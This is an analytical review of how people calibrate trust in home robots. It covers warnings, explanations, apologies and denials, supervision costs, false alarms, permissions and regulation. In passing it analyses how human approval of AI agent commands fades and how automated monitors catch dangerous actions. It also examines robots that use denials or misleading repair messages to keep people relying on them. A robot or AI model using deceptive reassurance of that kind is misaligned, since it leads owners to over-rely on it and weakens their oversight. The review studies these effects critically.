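overtrust: t > s and m > a

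undertrust: t < s and m < a

When someone gives the robot a task, the system assumes that they expect the robot to do it better than they would. If it also has evidence that the person would do better, it counts the choice as overtrust. For example, suppose a robot shelves vases safely 70% of the time and its owner does so 98% of the time. Handing the robot a vase would count as overtrust. If the owner instead had shaky hands and succeeded 60% of the time, shelving the vase without help would count as undertrust.

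These definitions do not cover mistaken beliefs that leave unchanged who should do the task. Suppose an owner succeeds 75% of the time and the robot 90%, but the owner thinks the robot succeeds 99% of the time. The owner is still right to hand over the vase. But the same mistake could lead them to leave the room when they should stay and watch, and this system would not detect it.

In the experiment, the drone's system warned people when they made an unwise choice and had also made one at either of the previous two checkpoints. The warning came just after the person chose automatic inspection. Depending on the group, it was a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or a speech balloon reading "This choice might not be a good idea."

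| Warning | People | Manual inspections, fine weather | Manual inspections, storm | Correct results, storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Triangle | 18 | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Tone | 22 | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Speech balloon | 29 | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Cartoon eyes | 19 | 20% | 37% | 62% |

Manual inspections rose significantly in all four groups that received warnings. The speech balloon worked best, significantly outperforming both the cartoon eyes and no warning. Okamura and Yamada suggest that it helped because it was the only warning that mentioned the person's choice. People who see a triangle can tell that something is wrong but have to work out what to do.

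The group with the speech balloon was also better at telling potholes from sound road than the group with no warning. The rise in correct results from 60% to 72% was not significant by itself, but it is about the size one would expect. If people are right 88% of the time by eye and the drone is right half the time, making 63% of the inspections by hand should give

0.63 × 88 + 0.37 × 50 ≈ 74%

and making 22% by hand should give about 58%.

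This is good evidence of better resolution. The drone's accuracy fell by 40 percentage points, and reliance on it fell by 46 points with the speech balloon and 7 without a warning. But the storm never cleared, so the experiment does not show whether people would have gone back to the drone once it was reliable again. Participants also received no warnings in fine weather, when a warning against every use of the drone might have reduced reliance just as much. Okamura and Yamada tested only overtrust. They analysed only 116 of their 194 participants because the other 78 steered the drone off course and ran out of time, so the comparison between warnings is less reliable.

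The inference would be harder for a home robot. The researchers set the drone's reliability and designed the photographs so that people would be right more than 75% of the time. A home robot given an unfamiliar request has no tested value for its own reliability, a, and if it has never seen its owner do the task, it has no value for the owner's accuracy, m, either.

Owners also hand over tasks for reasons other than trust. Okamura and Yamada propose multiplying m by a number, γ, that is below 1 when the person would rather not do the task. If an owner holding a baby would succeed 95% of the time, a γ of 0.8 reduces that to 76%, so the system would not warn against giving the task to a robot that succeeds 80% of the time. Leaving out the warning makes sense for plastic cups, but if the task involves an heirloom, the owner might prefer to hear it and put the baby down first.

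### Movements that show what went wrong

When a robot stops in front of a shelf, its owner can't easily tell whether it failed to see the vase, failed to reach it or is about to try again. In *Expressing Robot Incapability* (2018), Kwon, Huang and Dragan had robots show through movement what they were trying to do and why they could not do it. For example, an arm that cannot lift a heavy cup can take hold of it and start a lifting movement instead of just letting go. People understood the failures better and were more willing to work with the robot again.

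Someone who sees the arm strain at a heavy cup can infer that it will have trouble with a heavy vase but probably not with a sock. The movement could therefore improve functional specificity. Willingness to work with the robot again is weaker evidence, because an owner might also become more willing to hand it the vase.

Movement explains some failures better than others. A robot can stretch towards a shelf to show that it is too high, but it can't easily mime having mistaken a glass vase for the wall behind it. Ngo (2024) compared four ways for a real robot to explain why it had failed to pick up or place a block. The robot signalled with its head, either alone or combined with arm movements, a projected image or speech. It failed because the block was out of reach or the wrong size, or because it had gripped the block badly or not perceived it correctly. People preferred speech to gestures.

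The preference for speech is unsurprising, because speech can name the cause and the affected objects in one sentence. But an owner who likes a spoken explanation may still make the same unwise request the next day. Both methods also take time, so they suit a robot that has stopped safely better than one whose grip on a vase is slipping.

### Explanations that inform or persuade

Two experiments on explanations seem to conflict. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) varied a robot's ability and the content of its explanations, and found that explanations helped people judge when to comply with it. Nayyar and colleagues (2020) found that even uninformative messages made people follow an evacuation robot.

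The difference is mainly whether the explanation gives evidence that the robot's advice is right or wrong. Suppose a robot makes 100 suggestions about where to put things, and 80 are right. It adds "I can see the whole shelf" to 72 of the right suggestions and 6 of the wrong ones. Of the 78 suggestions with the message, 92% are right, compared with 36% of the 22 without it. An owner who accepts only suggestions with the message accepts 30% of the wrong suggestions and declines 10% of the right ones. That owner decides correctly 86 times in 100, compared with 80 for someone who accepts everything.

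Now suppose the robot adds "I have checked my plan" to every suggestion. Each suggestion still has an 80% chance of being right. If the phrase leads an owner who accepted 65% of suggestions at random to accept 90% at random, the under-reliance rate falls from 35% to 10%, but the over-reliance rate rises from 65% to 90%. The owner now accepts more suggestions whether they are right or wrong, so people who happened to meet a good robot would seem to have benefited from the message.

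The effect of a robot's message also depends on the situation. People leaving a building in an emergency have little time to judge whether a message means anything and may treat any message as a sign that the robot is working. Someone who makes repeated decisions with the same robot can learn which of its statements go with good advice. In the study of a disputed medicine time, a detailed explanation with system records changed whom people blamed but had no statistically significant effect on which time they chose.

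A sympathetic manner can raise trust without adding any information about the robot's ability. In a pilot study reported in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026), people searched for a missing laboratory robot with help from Misty, a small robot that ran the conversation without a hidden operator. In one task, Misty answered yes-or-no questions that narrowed down 24 suspects. In the other, people had to work out where the missing robot was from technical logs. Misty could not read the logs, so it could offer only general advice.

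One version of the robot Misty offered encouragement and help when people seemed stuck or frustrated. The other answered questions and occasionally said it was ready for more. People trusted the encouraging version significantly more afterwards, although their accuracy on the tasks did not reliably differ. The advantage in trust shrank when the robot had trouble with spoken language.

Trusting the encouraging version more may be reasonable, since offering help at the right moment is a real ability and makes a robot easier to work with. But that ability gives an owner no evidence that the robot can grip a vase securely. The groups may also have differed from the start, because dropouts and scheduling problems kept the assignment from being fully random.

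### Apologies, promises and denials

"Trust repair" is what a robot says or does to recover trust after a mistake. Its timing seems to matter. In *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015), Robinette, Howard and Wagner had a guide robot in a simulated evacuation make a mistake and then apologise, promise to do better, or give people a further reason to trust it. Each of these worked if the robot did it while asking people to follow it again, but not straight after the mistake.

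The speech balloon in the drone experiment also appeared when participants were making their choice. A robot that broke a cup in the morning might therefore influence its owner most by mentioning the cup when the owner asks it to move a vase in the afternoon. It could use that moment to reassure or warn the owner, but a more persuasive reassurance is more dangerous if the robot still drops things.

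Trust gets harder to repair when a robot keeps making mistakes. Esterwood and Robert (2021), in *Do You Still Trust Me?*, divide trustworthiness into ability, integrity and benevolence. In their 2023 experiment *Three Strikes and You Are Out!*, a robot co-worker made repeated mistakes and responded with apologies, denials, explanations or promises. None of these fully restored how trustworthy people thought it was, and denials were the least effective. This is encouraging for trust calibration, since a robot that keeps failing should lose trust. However, repeated failures don't all deserve the same response, because some severely disrupt a task while others are fairly harmless, as Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal point out in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*. They add that the cumulative effect of these failures on trust is not well understood.

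Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, studied decisions as well as ratings. They paid 19 people to play a hospital worker online and analysed the data from 16 of them. In each of 60 rounds, the participant either sent a simulated robot to deliver medicine by itself or steered it there. Participants also had to count coloured shapes, which stood for pills. The robot succeeded in 75% of the deliveries it made alone. After a failure, it gave a short explanation, a long explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial.

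The researchers fitted a model that treats a participant's trust as always either high or low and estimates which from the participant's choices. Participants always sent the robot on simple deliveries when their trust was high, and 51% of the time when it was low. A successful delivery moved a participant from low to high trust 21% of the time. The table gives the estimates for each message after a failure. The last column shows how often, based on those estimates, people would eventually send the robot if it always used that message and every delivery were simple.

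| Message after a failure | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high | Deliveries left to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | 88% | 0% | 87% |
| Short explanation | 83% | 0% | 83% |
| Long explanation | 74% | 10% | 80% |
| Apology and promise | 67% | 4% | 76% |

The last column depends on how often trust rises and falls. With denials, a person with low trust moves to high trust in 0.51 × 0.75 × 0.21, or 8.0%, of deliveries. A person with high trust moves to low trust in 0.25 × 0.12, or 3.0%. In the long run, the share of time spent with high trust is

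8.0 / (8.0 + 3.0) ≈ 73%

Such a person sends the robot every time while trust is high and 51% of the time while it is low, or 87% of the time overall. Mangalindan and colleagues describe the long explanation as the best way to repair trust that is already low. By this calculation, however, denial would keep people using the robot most often, because it prevents more of the loss of trust.

More use was not a good result in this experiment. Participants gained 50 points when the robot delivered successfully by itself, lost 100 when it failed, and gained 30 whenever they steered it. Sending the robot earned, on average,

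0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points

which is less than half of what steering earned. The robot would have needed a success rate above 87% to be worth sending. Over 60 rounds, a participant who always steered would have earned 1,800 points from deliveries, and one who always sent the robot would have averaged 750. Steering took effort, which the score did not count. But participants had instructions to maximise their score, and by that standard every message that kept them sending the robot encouraged over-reliance.

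The estimates are also imprecise. Even if the 16 participants had sent the robot in all 960 choices, it would have failed only about 240 times, or 60 times per message, split between high and low trust. With 30 failures per message at each trust level, the 95% margin of error on the difference between a denial and an apology would be about 20 percentage points, roughly the size of the difference itself. The robot gave a message every time it failed, so the messages can't be compared with silence.

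The good result for denials conflicts with Esterwood and Robert's finding, possibly because each round in the delivery experiment introduced a robot with a new name. A new robot that blames wrong room information is more believable than a single robot co-worker that denies one mistake after another. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denials that deceive people or shift blame from a robot that was at fault. They see no ethical problem with a truthful denial, such as saying that nobody was there to receive the medicine.

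In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) tested an apology from a real robot. Thirty students worked one at a time with a four-legged robot that had an arm, a speaker and a small screen for a face. The robot fetched foam bricks in one task and counted bricks in storage in the other. After a success, it showed a glad face. After a planned failure, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. The students rated their trust from 0 to 100 at each stage.

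| Stage | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After a success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After a failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| Share of the loss recovered | 44% | 38% |

Every student saw the apology, so there was no group to show how far trust would have recovered without one. Some of the rise may have come from a little more time with the robot, or from answering the same questions again.

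The apology seems to have restored the students' view of the robot's manner more than their view of its competence. In the fetching task, their rating of how well it met the needs of the task fell from 86 to 41 after the failure. After the apology, ratings of warmth returned to the high 70s, but ratings of competence and consistency reached only the low 60s. This is reasonable, since the apology gave no information about the fault. Averaging the two kinds of rating hides this difference, and a robot could score well on general trust because people like it.

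In the fetching task, trust fell further after the apology among the five students who had the most negative attitudes to robots beforehand. The apology did not help the five most positive students either. Each group had only five people, so these results are tentative, but an owner who already doubts a robot might benefit more from evidence that it can do the task than from an apology.

### Repair when the fault remains

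An apology that restores trust can make trust calibration better or worse, depending on whether the fault has been fixed. Suppose an owner believes a robot handles cups safely 95% of the time, but a worn gripper pad has reduced its real success rate to 75%. The robot drops a cup, and the owner's estimate falls to 80%. An apology then raises it to 90%, but the pad is still worn, so the owner's error grows from 5 percentage points to 15.

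If someone had replaced the pad and restored the success rate to 95% before the robot apologised, the same apology would have reduced the owner's error from 15 points to 5. Trust rises by the same amount in both cases, so both would count as successes in a study that measures only how much trust an apology restores.

In the delivery experiment, one of the long explanations was that a smudge on the robot's cameras had caused the mistake, and that it would not happen again because a staff member had cleaned the lens. But the chance of success stayed at 75% throughout the experiment, so a participant who believed the explanation would have expected better deliveries than the robots were going to make.

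It takes an owner a long time to check such a promise. A robot that still fails a quarter of the time has a 5.6% chance of succeeding ten times in a row (0.75¹⁰) and a 4.2% chance of eleven. So the owner would need 11 successes in a row to rule out an unchanged fault at the usual 95% confidence level.

An honest message might lower trust for some tasks and preserve it for others. A robot that has dropped a cup could say that one of its finger pads is worn and ask its owner not to give it glass until someone replaces the pad. This would protect the glass without discouraging the owner from letting the robot fold towels. The robot could wait to say that the fault is gone until it has passed a test, such as lifting a plastic cup 11 times. Researchers could evaluate such messages by fixing the fault for half of the participants and counting how often each group relies on the robot again. A good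 message would increase reliance only in the group whose robots were fixed.

### Mistakes by expressive robots

A robot's face and gestures can also affect how people react to its mistakes. An August 2026 article by researchers in Fortune (2026) reported that people become more suspicious of a humanoid that makes errors, especially an expressive one. The same article, reprinted by IMPO as *When Expressive Humanoid Robots Are Awkward, People Become Wary, Study Says*, adds that expressive cues seem to make people see a technical malfunction as a social violation. The underlying research is *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* by Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), published in *Science Robotics*.

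Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes an experiment in which fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a humanoid robot that a hidden operator controlled from a script. Pepper made eye contact, nodded and gestured with half of the men, and said the same things without moving to the rest. Each man chatted with the robot, picked the most useful item to have on a desert island, and ranked five paintings. Pepper then argued for a different item and criticised the ranking, and the researchers counted how often each man changed his mind to agree with it.

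Pepper behaved well in the first two rounds. In the third it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, asked the men to repeat themselves and gave illogical reasons for its advice. Trust ratings fell sharply for both versions, and the robot's influence over the men's choices fell by more than half. With the expressive version only, activity rose in frontal brain areas that people use to reason about others' intentions. Levels of oxytocin, a hormone associated with bonding, rose too, and men with higher levels trusted the expressive robot less.

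The evidence that mistakes reduced trust and influence is stronger than the evidence that people took offence. The researchers inferred from brain activity that people perceived a social violation, but one of the areas they measured also responds to uncertainty. They also report that people seemed surprised and worked harder to make sense of the situation, so confusion might explain part of the result. They had designed the errors as breaches of cooperative behaviour, such as interrupting someone, which is rude whoever does it. The experiment does not show that people would regard a dropped vase in the same way.

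It is also unclear whether mistakes damage trust more when a robot is expressive. Topoglu and colleagues conclude that expressiveness can make errors disproportionately damaging, but they report in IMPO that errors reduced trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive. Only the brain's response differed. Exploratory analyses found a chain from brain activity to oxytocin, lower trust and less influence only with the expressive robot. The errors always came last in the main sessions, when the men may also have been tired, although a check with a different order gave a little support for the same pattern. In Lee and colleagues' video study, a mistake lowered the ratings of a friendly-looking robot and a more machine-like one by about the same amount.

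The robot's loss of influence was probably a good outcome, because its reasons had stopped making sense. An expressive robot that quickly loses influence when it talks nonsense may be safer than one that keeps its influence because it is charming. The experiment cannot show whether this is true, because a preference among paintings has no right answer, so there is no way to measure how often people relied on the robot too much. The researchers still want to test apologies and to include women, other cultures and other robots.

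### The measures compared

Only the warnings in the drone experiment clearly reduced overtrust as shown by what people did. The confidence display for drivers and the relevant explanations may have reduced both overtrust and undertrust. Studies of the other interventions either recorded people's opinions or found that reliance rose or fell whether or not it was warranted.

| Measure | Effect on overtrust | Effect on undertrust | Setting and sample | Type of evidence |
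|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display for drivers | Possibly reduced, as drivers chose modes better | Possibly reduced, for the same reason | Real robot on a slalom course; 12 people without it, 16 with it | Behaviour and ratings |
| Constant reliability indicator | Little sign of a reduction; manual inspections rose from 15% to 22% | Not tested | Simulated drone; 28 people | Behaviour |
| Speech balloon after a doubtful choice | Reduced; manual inspections rose from 17% to 63% | Not tested | Simulated drone; 29 people | Behaviour |
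| Explanations with relevant content | Reduced, as people judged better when to comply | Probably reduced, for the same reason | Robots of differing ability | Behaviour |
| Uninformative messages | Probably increased | Reduced only if the robot is right | Evacuation robot | Behaviour |
| Encouraging conversation | Possibly increased; trust rose but accuracy did not | Not tested | Real robot without a hidden operator; pilot study | Ratings and task accuracy |
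| Explanation, apology or denial after a failed delivery | Probably increased, since sending the robot lost points | Could not occur under the scoring | Online simulation; 16 people | Behaviour, through a model of trust |
| Sad face and apology | Unknown; trust recovered by 38% to 44% of the loss | Unknown | Real four-legged robot; 30 people | Mainly ratings |
| Expressive manner | Unclear; influence fell after errors with or without it | Not tested | Real humanoid with a hidden operator; 50 men | Behaviour, ratings and body measurements |

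## Who should supervise a robot in the home

Warnings and confidence displays help only if someone or something acts on them. In a home, that could be a household member, a run-time monitor that stops the robot automatically, or a remote operator who watches through the robot's cameras. The manufacturer also supervises, by deciding what the robot may do and changing its software when the robot fails.

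| Supervisor | Information available | Time to act | Likely failures | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household member | The whole room, and which objects matter most | About a second, if in the room | Stops paying attention, or approves without looking | Experiments with software agents; little from homes |
| Run-time monitor | Camera images, forces and the robot model's internal activity | A fraction of a second | Missed failures and false alarms, especially in unfamiliar rooms | Mostly simulated tasks |
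| Remote operator | Whatever the cameras show | Seconds to minutes | Busy, disconnected, or unaware of what the household wants | Mostly descriptions of the service |
| Manufacturer | Its own tests, and failures in many homes if owners share them | Days to months | Tests under the wrong conditions, or puts sales first | Company tests; legal duties whose effect is unproven |

A vase that slips from a robot's gripper one metre above the floor lands in about 0.45 seconds. A person across the room could not catch it, but might have stopped the robot earlier, when it gripped the vase by the rim. A software monitor can react to the slip itself, but Pagliarani and colleagues warn that software that intervenes only at the limit of safety may do so abruptly, or too late for any safe movement.

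Only the household knows that a vase belonged to a grandmother or that a toddler is about to wake up, but the manufacturer can compare many homes. Suppose an update raises a robot's failure rate from 1% to 2%. An owner who gives the robot 30 tasks a day would see about 18 failures in a month instead of 9, and might not notice the change. A manufacturer that sent the update to 100 such homes first would expect 60 failures on the first day instead of 30.

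### When watching pays

Let p be the robot's chance of failing, L the loss if it fails, s the share of that loss that watching prevents, and c the cost of watching. Without a watcher, the average loss is p × L. Watching removes a share s of it, so it pays when

p × L × s > c

If a robot has a 20% chance of dropping an $80 vase and watching prevents 90% of the loss, watching saves on average

0.20 × 80 × 0.90 = $14.40

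If watching takes six minutes and the owner values their time at $20 an hour, it costs $2 and is well worth it.

A wrong belief about how often the robot fails can reverse the decision to watch it, and when the object is valuable, overtrust can cost far more than undertrust. An owner who thinks the robot fails 2% of the time expects watching to save $1.44, less than the $2 it costs, so they leave the room. Underestimating the failure rate this way costs them $12.40 on average. An owner who overestimates the failure rate, and watches a robot that really fails 2% of the time, spends $2 to save $1.44, wasting 56 cents.

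An owner can be wrong about a robot's failure rate and still make the right choice about whether to watch it. Watching the robot with the vase breaks even when the failure rate is 2 / (80 × 0.90), or about 2.8%. An owner who believes the rate is 5% when it is 20% has badly calibrated trust but is still right to watch, because both rates are above 2.8%. For a $2 plastic cup, watching isn't worth the cost even if the robot is certain to drop the cup.

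The owner could also do the task by hand. If shelving the vase takes them one minute and they drop 1 vase in 100, the average cost is 33 cents of time plus 80 cents of breakage, or $1.13. Watching the robot costs $2, plus $1.60 for the losses that watching does not prevent, or $3.60. So watching a robot do a job the owner could do in a minute makes little sense, unless the owner cannot lift the vase or wants to learn what the robot can do.

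### How attention fades

The 90% in this example assumes that the owner notices the problem in time. When failures are rare, most checks find nothing, and people may stop checking carefully. For example, Claude Code, an Anthropic AI agent that writes and runs computer programs, traditionally asked users to approve commands before it ran them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

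Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% of those that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

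Having the testers supervise alongside the automated check would have blocked only six more commands, bringing the total to 943, or 90%.

Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check the default. The testers also knew someone was evaluating them, and they had no projects of their own at risk. An owner standing beside an heirloom would probably be more careful. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Those who approve requests quickly may also reach 50 requests sooner.

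In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's individual requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Most individual requests are probably harmless, and people may reject a plan because they want something else. Even so, the difference suggests that people consider a whole plan more carefully than a series of small requests.

Fading attention can also make watching a robot cost more than it saves. Suppose, using the testers' rates, that an owner prevents 17% of the loss when the robot is new and 5% after a few months. With a 20% failure rate and an $80 vase, watching saves $2.72 on average at first and 80 cents later, but it still costs $2. The owner may still believe the vase is protected. How quickly attention fades in real homes is unknown.

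### People supervising agents without bodies

Giving people more to do might keep them attentive. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an assistant running on OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5-turbo. The assistant planned each of six simulated tasks and then carried out the plan step by step. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each step, some could do both, and some could do neither.

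Participants then said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result. The researchers counted trust as calibrated if a person trusted a perfect plan or distrusted a flawed one. Trust was calibrated about 50% of the time, whether or not people could edit the plan.

Three of the six original plans were perfect and three were flawed, so someone who trusted every plan would also have scored 50%. Many participants seem to have trusted nearly every plan. Across the four groups, participants' trust was calibrated 75% to 97% of the time on tasks that began with a perfect plan, but only 3% to 27% of the time on tasks that began with a flawed one. Checking each step did not make their trust in the results better calibrated either.

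The effect on the work itself depended on whether there was a mistake people could correct. The table shows how often the assistant produced a correct result on three of the tasks.

| Task | Main problem | No involvement | Editing the plan | Checking steps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set and change alarms | None in the plan | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Exchange currency | The plan put two transactions in one step | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
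| Plan a trip to Japan | The assistant often chose an unsuitable itinerary | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |

People who edited the alarm plan made good work worse. Those who checked the steps of the trip fixed some bad itineraries, but more than three-quarters of the results were still wrong. Being involved in either stage also increased participants' mental load.

These agents had no body, and each step could wait for approval, whereas a robot's owner can approve "put the vase on the shelf" but not each movement of its wrist. GPT-3.5-turbo is also far weaker than current models. Better models will more often start with a good plan, which is when people's edits did the most harm. Research on robots that use language models cannot yet replace this study. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 86 such studies in *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* and found them largely exploratory, with widely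 varying methods.

### Alarms that are usually false

A run-time monitor could spare the household from constant watching by calling someone only when the robot seems likely to fail. Suppose a robot does 30 tasks a day and fails at 5% of them. Its monitor catches 80% of failures and raises false alarms on 10% of successes. Each day it produces

30 × 0.05 × 0.80 = 1.2 real alarms

30 × 0.95 × 0.10 = 2.85 false alarms

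That makes about four alarms a day, 30% of them real. The table adds the figures for a better robot with the same monitor.

| Per day | Robot fails 5% of the time | Robot fails 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Real alarms | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| False alarms | 2.85 | 2.97 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 30% | 7% |
| Failures without an alarm | 0.3 | 0.06 |

With the better robot, the owner gets about one real alarm and about 12 false ones every four days. They would be right to trust each alarm less, but they might also trust the robot less because a poor monitor keeps predicting failures that don't happen.

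An alarm with a 7% chance of being real can still be worth checking. By the rule for watching, checking on the $80 vase is worth about $5 if it prevents 90% of the loss. Checking on a $2 cup is worth about 13 cents, so the owner can sensibly ignore that alarm. But someone who has ignored dozens of alarms about cups may also ignore one about the vase. A monitor could reduce this risk by not raising alarms about cheap, unbreakable objects. To make half of all alarms real with the better robot, designers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 10% to about 0.8% without missing more failures.

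Sending the alarms to remote operators would save the household's attention but take up the operators' time. If each alarm took five minutes, operators would spend about 338 hours a day on 1,000 homes with the less reliable robot. They would still spend about 268 hours a day on 1,000 homes with the more reliable robot, which fails one-fifth as often, because most of the alarms are false. A company under pressure to cut costs might make its monitors less sensitive.

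The robot could also respond to most alarms itself. When the automated check blocks Claude Code, it usually looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user about every action. A robot could similarly put the vase down and try another grip before calling anyone. A false alarm would then cause only a short delay, provided the robot could put the vase down safely.

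### Confirmation and permission

Several simple rules could reduce the need for constant supervision, but researchers have not tested any of them properly with household robots.

| Rule | Nearest test | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The robot asks before irreversible acts | Software users approved most dangerous commands | Household members would pay more attention if questions were rare |
| The owner gives permission task by task | Records of permissions that software users set | Narrow permissions would prevent over-reliance on robots |
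| The robot needs fresh checks after an update | None | Checks would reveal skills that had become worse |
| Children, guests and people with dementia have separate permissions | Experiments on odd requests and a disputed medicine time | Separate permissions would prevent harm |

**Irreversible acts.** Guests in Salem and colleagues' study were more reluctant to do things they could not undo. A robot could ask before throwing away papers or handing out medicine, and Pagliarani and colleagues suggest that it could postpone an irreversible act while it gathers more information. But it should ask rarely. A household confirming all 30 daily tasks would answer 50 questions in under two days. If only one task in 30 needed confirmation, reaching 50 questions would take about seven weeks, and the spacing might also make them less tiring.

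Confirmation protects against mistaken requests better than against clumsy execution, so the rule has to cover actions that would have irreversible effects if they went wrong, as well as actions that are meant to be irreversible.

An owner might set a robot's permissions by task, for example by letting it fold towels alone, letting it carry plates only while someone is home, and forbidding it to touch glass. This would build functional specificity into the robot's settings. But Anthropic's records suggest that people tire of such detail. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Claude Code's automated mode now ignores the broadest rules. A robot's manufacturer could also disallow permissions as broad as "handle anything in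 the kitchen".

Owners can rarely collect enough evidence to justify letting a robot handle valuable objects unsupervised. In the vase example, leaving the robot alone makes sense if it fails less than about 2.8% of the time, but the owner would need to see 107 successes in a row to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence. Owners therefore have to rely on the manufacturer's tests for valuables, though their own trials may be enough for plastic cups.

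**Software updates.** An update can improve one skill and damage another. For example, extra training on grasping made one robot worse at opening drawers. Permission for the affected tasks could lapse until the robot passes a new check. Twenty successes in a row would rule out only failure rates above about 14%, so a check at home could reveal a badly damaged skill but not a small decline. To find small declines, the manufacturer would have to release the update to a few homes first. It should also tell owners which tasks have changed, because repeating every check after every update would soon become another source of fatigue.

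**Different people in the home.** A confirmation is only as reliable as the judgment of the person who gives it. In the medicine study, participants suggested that a child had changed the robot's settings while playing, or that a relative had edited them while making a reminder. Wang and colleagues add that a hacker or an abusive partner could change them on purpose. The situation in the study was invented, but any of these could happen with a shared robot.

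Everyone in the house should be able to stop the robot, but not everyone needs to be able to start a risky task. Guests do not know the robot's record, and the guests in the friend's house often went along with the robot's odd requests. A person with dementia may not remember when a medicine is due, so the robot could ask a carer instead. But a robot that refers every decision to a carer would take away choices the person can still make. The person and their family could agree in advance which tasks need a second opinion.

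### Standards and law

Standards and laws place most of the responsibility for a robot's safety on the manufacturer. They cover injury in much more detail than over-reliance. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) found a similar imbalance in research, with most of the 121 studies it reviewed focusing on physical safety.

The main international standard for personal care robots is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots*, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2014). It covers safe design, protective measures and information for users. Its published scope extends to pets and property where appropriate, and to use under conditions that a manufacturer can reasonably foresee. A manufacturer could hardly call over-reliance unforeseeable after the experiments in which people followed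 faulty robots. But this is an argument about how to apply the standard, because the published scope does not mention over-reliance.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft revision, limits its scope primarily to human safety, so it would cover injuries more clearly than property damage. For most hazards, it lists safe design first, then safeguards, then information for users. It includes clauses on autonomous decisions, people's awareness of robots and unauthorised use. In September 2026, Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported that the revision was in final approval. None of the five ISO texts on humanoid and legged robots that the article discusses had yet been published.

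According to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee objects that the revision has no limits, test methods or enforcement for the complexities of people and robots working together. The 2024 draft does include a clause on verification for each general hazard, so Lee's criticism is strongest where the danger depends on how people behave, for example if an owner starts leaving the robot unsupervised too soon.

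BS 8611, a non-binding British guide to the ethical design of robots, treats deception and loss of trust as ethical hazards that designers should assess.

The European Union's new Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027. An earlier text from the Council of the EU (2023) refers to protecting consumers and, where appropriate, property from the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Ignoring an instruction to watch a robot might count as such misuse. If so, a manufacturer could not rely only on a manual that tells owners to watch the robot at all times.

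The regulation also requires independent assessment of some safety components that keep changing through machine learning, according to a summary by the European Parliament. A system that detects people and continues to learn might need this assessment, but software that chooses how to grip a vase might not count as a safety component.

The EU's AI Act addresses over-reliance more directly, in Article 14, which requires that people overseeing a high-risk system can stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much (automation bias). But a 2026 amendment changed how the Act applies to machines. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must add the corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. A memorandum published by the Northern Ireland Assembly lists human oversight as one of these requirements.

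For up to 18 months after January 2027, the Machinery Regulation may therefore apply without these additions. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the regulation's general health and safety requirements will apply in full during that time, but that the effect of the change will depend on what the Commission writes. It is also unclear how a duty designed around trained overseers would work in a home. The AI Act places duties on users it calls "deployers", but that term excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

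The newest rules on humanoids deal with technical standards and security rather than how far owners should trust them. China has approved its first six national standards for humanoid robots, which take effect on 1 April 2027. According to 家电网's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026), five set technical requirements for areas such as the robot's body, perception and decision-making, and the sixth covers testing in simulation. The announcement does not mention over-reliance. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission added foreign-made advanced robots, including humanoids, to a list of security risks in July 2026. Le Fil Robotique's *Les restrictions de la FCC sur les robots* (2026) explains that new models on the list cannot get the authorisation they generally need for sale. This may protect owners from spying, but it doesn't help them judge whether a robot can manage a task such as carrying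 a vase.

### Informing owners or restricting robots

One approach is to give owners better information and let them decide. A study group of the engineering association IEEE recommends that a humanoid's appearance match its abilities and that people be able to understand and interrupt everything it does, according to Rocking Robots' *IEEE report calls for new standards to safely integrate humanoid robots*. The group's framework also includes training for users, according to The Robot Report.

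Owners know best what their possessions are worth and which risks they will accept. Restrictions can also make a robot useless. Pagliarani and colleagues note that robots designed only to avoid contact may stop or withdraw so often that people cannot work with them. People who cannot do a task themselves, such as carrying a cup, lose the most when a robot is restricted from doing it.

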